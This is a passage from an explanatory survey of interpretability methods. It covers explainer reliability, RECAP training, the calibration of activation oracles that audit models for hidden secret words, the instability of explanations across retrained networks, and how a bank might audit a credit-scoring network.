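| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Original recipe | 84.2 | 82.4 | 77.8 | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 0.89 |
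| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Original recipe | 77.5 | 73.6 | 81.3 | 1.50 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4 | 69.6 | 72.8 | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the usefulness and prevented much of the growth in false claims, but most of its claims still lacked support. The new reward also doesn't require claims to be true. Lek and colleagues add that they can't attribute the whole improvement to the reward because of differences in how they ran the models.

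### Training the target so that claims can be checked

Dingeto changes the target instead of the explainer. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to one of the target's layers while the target trains. They have to predict chosen facts from the activations, such as which of 64 words occurred recently. The target minimises

language-modelling loss + w · prediction loss,

so it learns to keep those facts easy to read. Afterwards, a tester trains a new linear classifier on the activations and compares its output with what the verbalizer claims. Using a new classifier matters because the original predictors could have developed private codes with the target.

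In the template stories, new NLAs for RECAP models got the chosen facts right almost 100% of the time, and none of the five runs produced a code. The target's prediction loss rose by only 0.001. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small pre-trained language model. The NLA's statements about the chosen words were true 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. The classifier was much more reliable than the NLA. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP.

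The classifier also detects deliberately chosen false words better than the reconstruction score does. Dingeto replaced true words in the explanations with whichever false words kept the reconstruction score highest. These replacements lowered the score by an average of 0.022, compared with 0.173 for random false words. The classifier detected them with an AUC of 0.952, while one trained on the ordinary model performed at chance.

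RECAP protects only the facts chosen in advance, and it gave no advantage for words outside that list. The protection also wears off when the target changes. After 250 steps of fine-tuning without the predictors, a newly trained classifier's AUC on the chosen words had fallen from about 0.99 to 0.84, and after 2,000 steps it was close to that of an ordinary model. Applying the prediction loss at every tenth step preserved more of the protection. A fact can also be readable from the target's activations without the target using it. Altering the activations that held the chosen facts barely changed the model's behaviour.

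### How far to trust an oracle's confidence

An oracle's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the oracle is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* compares five measures on four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and applies each measure to 6,000 samples per oracle. Each target hid one of 20 secret words, and the oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time.

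| Measure | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring candidates | Compute the oracle's probability for each of the 20 words and rescale them to add up to 1 | Separates right from wrong answers best on every oracle |
| Agreement | Sample 20 answers and take the share of the most common one | Best calibrated when the answer is free text |
| Answer probability | Multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens | About as good as agreement once rescaled with labelled examples |
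| Fixed labels | Compute the probabilities of five labels from "very low" to "very high" | Some useful signal |
| Stated number | Ask for a confidence from 0 to 100 | No useful signal |

An oracle's probabilities therefore help predict whether its answer is right, but its stated confidence does not. In two samples from a model hiding "blue", the oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer. Confidence measured by agreement was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. The largest Qwen oracle stated higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong than when it was right.

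Scoring the candidates also improved accuracy, more than doubling it in the best case. When the oracle answers in free text, generic words such as "secret" take probability away from the hidden word. But with scoring, the oracle must choose from the list, so it will name a candidate even if the real answer is missing.

Agreement between repeated answers can also be used to filter out wrong ones. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each secret-word question and kept a question only if at least eight agreed. Precision rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of questions remained. Out of 100 questions, an auditor would keep about 18 right answers and one wrong one, and discard roughly 28 right answers.

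All these figures come from questions with one-word answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes to a question's wording moved their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. An auditor should therefore calibrate an oracle with the same kind of question and the same wording as in the real audit.

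## What to conclude when retrained networks get different explanations

If a network's explanation changes every time someone retrains it, it is tempting to stop trusting the explanation. The reasoning usually goes like this:

1. The retrained copies behave alike.
2. A good explanation depends only on how a network behaves.
3. The copies' explanations differ.
4. Therefore, at least one of the explanations is wrong.

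The conclusion follows only if we add the premise that each behaviour has exactly one correct explanation. Without it, two different explanations can both be right, even if only behaviour matters. The retraining experiments support step 3, as long as the differences exceed the noise floor, but the other premises often fail.

### Copies that agree only on the test data

Copies that are about equally accurate can still make different decisions, though similar accuracy is the usual evidence that they behave alike. *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, 2022) compared equally good models for credit and insurance decisions. When each model accepted half the applicants, two models disagreed on 4% to 13% of the applicants.

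Copies that agree on every test case can still compute different functions. In the earlier example of two identical income columns, networks that rely on different columns will disagree when a clerk corrects an error in only one column. Both explanations were right, and the difference between them revealed a risk that the test results could not. *Position* (2026) describes a more general form of the problem. When a network is on the verge of learning a new ability, random variation in training can produce clusters of networks that generalise differently and have different internal mechanisms.

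Copies can also give nearly the same prediction for a client but differ on similar clients, which is enough to change the explanation scores. Brunet and colleagues trained 200 small networks on artificial data with two features and kept the best 3%, which were between 93.3% and 93.6% accurate. For one input, these networks gave nearly the same prediction, but their slopes pointed in very different directions. On two of the three real datasets, how much networks disagreed about a client's risk was almost unrelated to how much they disagreed about the reasons. A bank therefore can't find the clients with unstable explanations by looking for unstable predictions.

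### Different mechanisms, same behaviour

The second premise is reasonable for a functional explanation, such as a formula or decision tree, but false for a mechanistic one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's intermediate activations. Networks with identical outputs can need different explanations to be explained faithfully in the latter sense, because their intermediate activations can differ.

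In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) deliberately built such networks. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, some of which sort the list while others look for duplicates, and made 100 transformers for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. An explainer that described them all the same way would be stable, but its description would be wrong for many of them.

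Ordinary training can also produce different mechanisms. Networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock, first represent each number as a point on a circle. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two ways they can then compute the sum. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. The Pizza algorithm averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the average is in.

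Whether these count as different depends on the level of description, because different steps can carry out the same general method. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the correct answer is the one that all the sets share. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The networks' sets are approximate, but the principle is similar.

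### Many explanations for one fixed network

The missing premise, that each behaviour has one correct explanation, fails even for a single network that nobody retrains. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation identifiable if the criteria for a valid explanation leave only one candidate, and they tested two common strategies for finding it:

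- **Circuit first.** Find a part of the network, called a circuit, that gives the right outputs when everything else is removed. Then work out which logical operation each of its units performs.
- **Algorithm first.** Choose a possible algorithm, then look for units whose activations match its steps. To test a match, copy a unit's activation from one input into the network's run on another, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

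Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, which should be 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then repeated the search on networks with two to five units per hidden layer.

| Strategy | Perfect explanations of the main example | Median with 2 units per layer | Median with 5 units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 45,543 interpretations of 85 circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
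| Algorithm first | 159 ways to place two algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way to place an algorithm. Networks had fewer interpretations when they had to learn several logical operations at once, so spare capacity is probably one reason there are so many. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

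The counts exaggerate how much the explanations differ, though. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, but these reduce to six if we count only those that give some unit a different value for some input. For example, let P mean "the inputs are not both 1" and Q mean "both inputs are 0". Two of the interpretations differ only in whether a later unit computes "P or Q" or just "P", which always have the same value because P is true whenever Q is. The six still differ, and other explanations place the same step in different units, which matters to anyone who wants to edit the network.

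Language models can also have several sets of units that produce the same effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three small models questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 units and replaced their activations with those from a simpler question, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" This often changed the model's preferred answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no units in common could each change it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had weakly preferred the right answer, but in 4 of the 13 where it had strongly preferred it. Yavuz chose the line between weak and strong preference after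 looking at some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

### Stricter tests or several explanations

One reply is to demand more of an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a study in which a brain scanner seemed to find a dead fish responding to photographs, gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1. Units A and B both copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either unit is 1. There are three possible circuits:

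| Circuit | Output with the other units set to 0 | Predicted output if someone forces A to 1 | Predicted output if someone forces B to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | X | 1 | X |
| B only | X | X | 1 |
| A and B | X | 1 | 1 |
| Actual network | X | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass the usual test in the first column of results. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't single one out, because A and B are interchangeable. Forcing each unit to 1 distinguishes the circuits, since only the one with both units predicts the results. The right interventions are obvious here, but finding them in a large network is an open problem.

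The other reply is to accept several explanations, as long as each serves a stated purpose, such as predicting the network's outputs or changing them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate using different basic quantities without changing any prediction. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) questions whether networks have a single correct breakdown into parts, and ranks faithfulness to the mechanism above agreement between seeds.

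Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that a network's own computations contain one ideal explanation, which researchers should try to recover. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even if this is true, researchers still need evidence that singles out that explanation. Both views lead to much the same practical advice, which is to use interventions to rule out as many explanations as possible and then report all those that remain.

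A narrower version of the argument from instability still holds despite these objections. If two explanations predict different outputs for the same input, but both copies give the same output for it, at least one explanation is wrong about that input. This is true regardless of how the copies behave on other inputs or how many explanations are correct, and anyone who can run the copies can check it.

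### Auditing one deployed network

Someone auditing a network already in use needs an explanation that is faithful to that network. It doesn't matter whether retrained versions would get the same explanation. If the deployed credit network penalises clients for long employment, the bank has a problem even if no retrained version does this. The audit no longer applies once the bank replaces the network.

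Two auditors of the same copy of a network should reach compatible conclusions, but their choice of settings can prevent this. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this for the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Mahale used thousands of combinations of published settings to search one copy of GPT-2 small for circuits that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers performed the task and how many components were involved.

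The two statements in a pair differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement credited many components in the early layers and appeared 41.1% of the time. The second most common credited a few components in the late layers and appeared 28.5% of the time. Even when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs differed. The random seed had almost no effect, so an auditor who varied only the seed would have seen a misleadingly stable result. Mahale proposes that a statement should be filed only if it is the result for at least 80% of reasonable settings, or 95% under a stricter standard.

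These circuits also did different things, with functional agreement barely above chance. By contrast, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that structurally different circuits were functionally interchangeable in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The results may conflict because that study varied the inputs, while Mahale varied seven kinds of setting. An auditor should check whether different circuits do the same job before treating them as one finding.

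### Learning about the data or the training method

If a scientist trains a network on medical records to find out what predicts a disease, a claim that holds for only one training run is of little use. *But Are You Sure?* warns that when several models are nearly optimal, explaining one of them may reveal little about the process that produced the data. The scientist should retrain the network and keep the claims that still hold.

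An explanation that survives retraining can still be wrong, because copies trained on the same records share any coincidence in them. If patients in one hospital happened to be both older and sicker, every seed may lead to the same misleading rule. Claims about the wider population also need to survive training on new samples of patients, and claims about cause and effect need evidence from outside the network. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) similarly argues that if two accounts of a hidden factor imply exactly the same observations, accuracy on those observations, however many there are, can't show which account is true.

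*Position* notes that comparing networks trained with different random seeds treats whatever is specific to one seed as noise. This suits research on what a training method usually produces, but not research on why one run failed.

### Giving reasons to a rejected applicant

A person who is refused a loan by a neural network needs an explanation of that network's decision, but the explanation might have been different for an equally accurate retrained copy. Brunet and colleagues measured how often this happens. For each of three datasets, they trained 100 networks that differed only in their random seeds and calculated Shapley values for 1,000 people. They also compared a broader group of top-performing models that differed in type and settings. They used the same random samples to calculate every model's Shapley values, so differences in sampling can't account for the results.

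| Dataset | Top three reasons differ, seeds only | A top reason reverses direction, seeds only | Top three reasons differ, varied models | A top reason reverses direction, varied models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 51–72% | 2–8% | 79–84% | 37–47% |
| Loan repayments | 36–54% | 2–3% | 60–67% | 7–11% |
| Car insurance claims | 43–48% | under 1% | 77–78% | 13–19% |

The ranges cover two ways of calculating the scores. Two lists count as different if even one of their three reasons differs, so the first figure may make the disagreement seem worse than it is. A reversal is more serious because it means that, for example, an applicant's existing credit would count against them in one network and in their favour in an equally good one.

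Brunet and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may differ because they are faithful to networks that differ. US law also gives lenders a reason to prefer faithful explanations. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), a lender must state the principal reasons for a rejection, and reasons from a credit scoring system must relate only to factors it actually scored. The lender therefore can't replace the reasons from the network that made the decision with more stable ones from other copies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a US regulator withdrew its guidance on complex models in 2025, but the legal duty to give reasons remains. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from January 2027.

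A reason that accurately describes how a network made its decision can still be bad advice. If an applicant closes two credit cards because of it, and the bank retrains its network in the meantime, closing them may no longer help. The bank should say which network the reasons come from and how long that network will stay in use. It could also mark the reasons that most retrained copies share, since these are safer to act on. A more thorough solution is to make each decision with several networks together, as described earlier. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also found that this makes explanations agree more.

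If the copies disagree about the decision as well as the reasons, the applicant has a stronger complaint. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that equally well-justified models give equally well-justified predictions. Unless the lender has a good reason to prefer the model it chose, its decisions are open to challenge at least as often as the models disagree, even if it explains them better.

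### A decision table for ten copies

Suppose a bank trains ten copies of its credit network with different seeds, explains each one and counts how many explanations contain a given claim. If k of n explanations contain it and p = k/n, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The true rate is the share of explanations that would contain the claim if the bank could train and explain an unlimited number of copies. If 4 out of 10 explanations contain the claim, the interval for the true rate is about 17% to 69%. If all 10 do, the interval is from about 72% to 100%.

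| Claim (invented data) | Copies | 95% interval | In the deployed copy? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments raise the predicted risk | 10 | 72–100% | Yes | Report it for the deployed copy and for networks trained this way |
| Debt matters more than income | 7 | 40–89% | Yes | Report it for the deployed copy, and train more copies before generalising |
| Only the first income column matters | 4 | 17–69% | Yes | Report it to the auditor, but tell other readers only that income matters if the other copies agree |
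| Long employment raises the predicted risk | 1 | 2–40% | Yes | Investigate |
| Renting a home raises the predicted risk | 1 | 2–40% | No | Drop it |

Every positive finding about the deployed copy should first pass a fidelity check on that copy. The bank shouldn't discard a finding just because it is rare. The claim about long employment may be an error by the explainer, or it may be a real fault in the one network that makes decisions. To test it, the bank can increase the length of employment in some realistic applications and see whether the predicted risk rises. If it does, the bank could replace the deployed copy with one of the other nine.

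A claim that appears in all ten explanations may still be missing from many explanations of other retrained copies. A claim that appears in 72% of explanations overall has about a 4% chance of appearing in all ten, so a bank that checks a hundred such claims should expect about four to do so. Supporting a rate above 90% takes 35 copies whose explanations all include the claim.

The interval also describes how often the explainer makes the claim, which can differ from how often the claim is true. An explainer that ignores its target could make the same false claim about all ten copies. An explainer that detects a real pattern 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of reporting it for all ten copies, even if every copy has it.

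### Tracing a disagreement to its source

If one copy's explanation blames low income for defaults and another's blames short employment, the bank can look for the source in this order:

1. **The explainer.** Measure its noise floor on the first copy, then vary its settings. If the explanation switches between income and employment in either test, the bank can't yet blame the copies.
2. **The fit.** Measure each explanation's fidelity to its own copy. If both are low, the explainer may be choosing between two poor descriptions, and a longer formula or deeper tree may settle the disagreement.
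3. **The function.** Find or create realistic clients for whom the explanations predict different results, such as people with low incomes and long employment, and run both copies on them. If the copies differ as the explanations predict, both explanations may be right. If the copies agree, at least one explanation is wrong about those clients.
4. **The mechanism.** If the explanations are about internal steps and the copies' outputs agree, change the activations that each explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes as predicted.

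Ordinary test clients may not be enough for the third step. If nearly everyone with a low income has also been employed only briefly, the data contain few people who could help tell the two explanations apart.

For the fourth step, Sun and Toneva offer a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying it. They create new versions of each network with the same algorithm by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They check whether a network's internal representations are closer to its altered version's than to the other network's. If neither the altered version nor the other network is consistently closer, the two networks probably share an algorithm. They score each pair from 0 for different algorithms to 1 for the same one. Pairs of different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while a sorting algorithm paired with a counting one averaged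 0.01.

The test requires knowing which parts of the network don't matter. In trained language models, that means finding a circuit first, and Mahale's results show how much the circuit can depend on the settings used to find it. The bank should repeat the test with circuits found with several settings before concluding that two copies work differently.

If no test distinguishes the explanations, the bank can report both or look for a broader claim that covers them, such as "financial insecurity leads to default". A broader claim is more likely to hold after retraining but may be less informative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found this trade-off in language models. Circuits made of large components were consistent across inputs but looked much the same for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual units were specific to a task but varied from input to input. Before adopting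 the broader claim, the bank should check that it would be false of a network that had learned something else.
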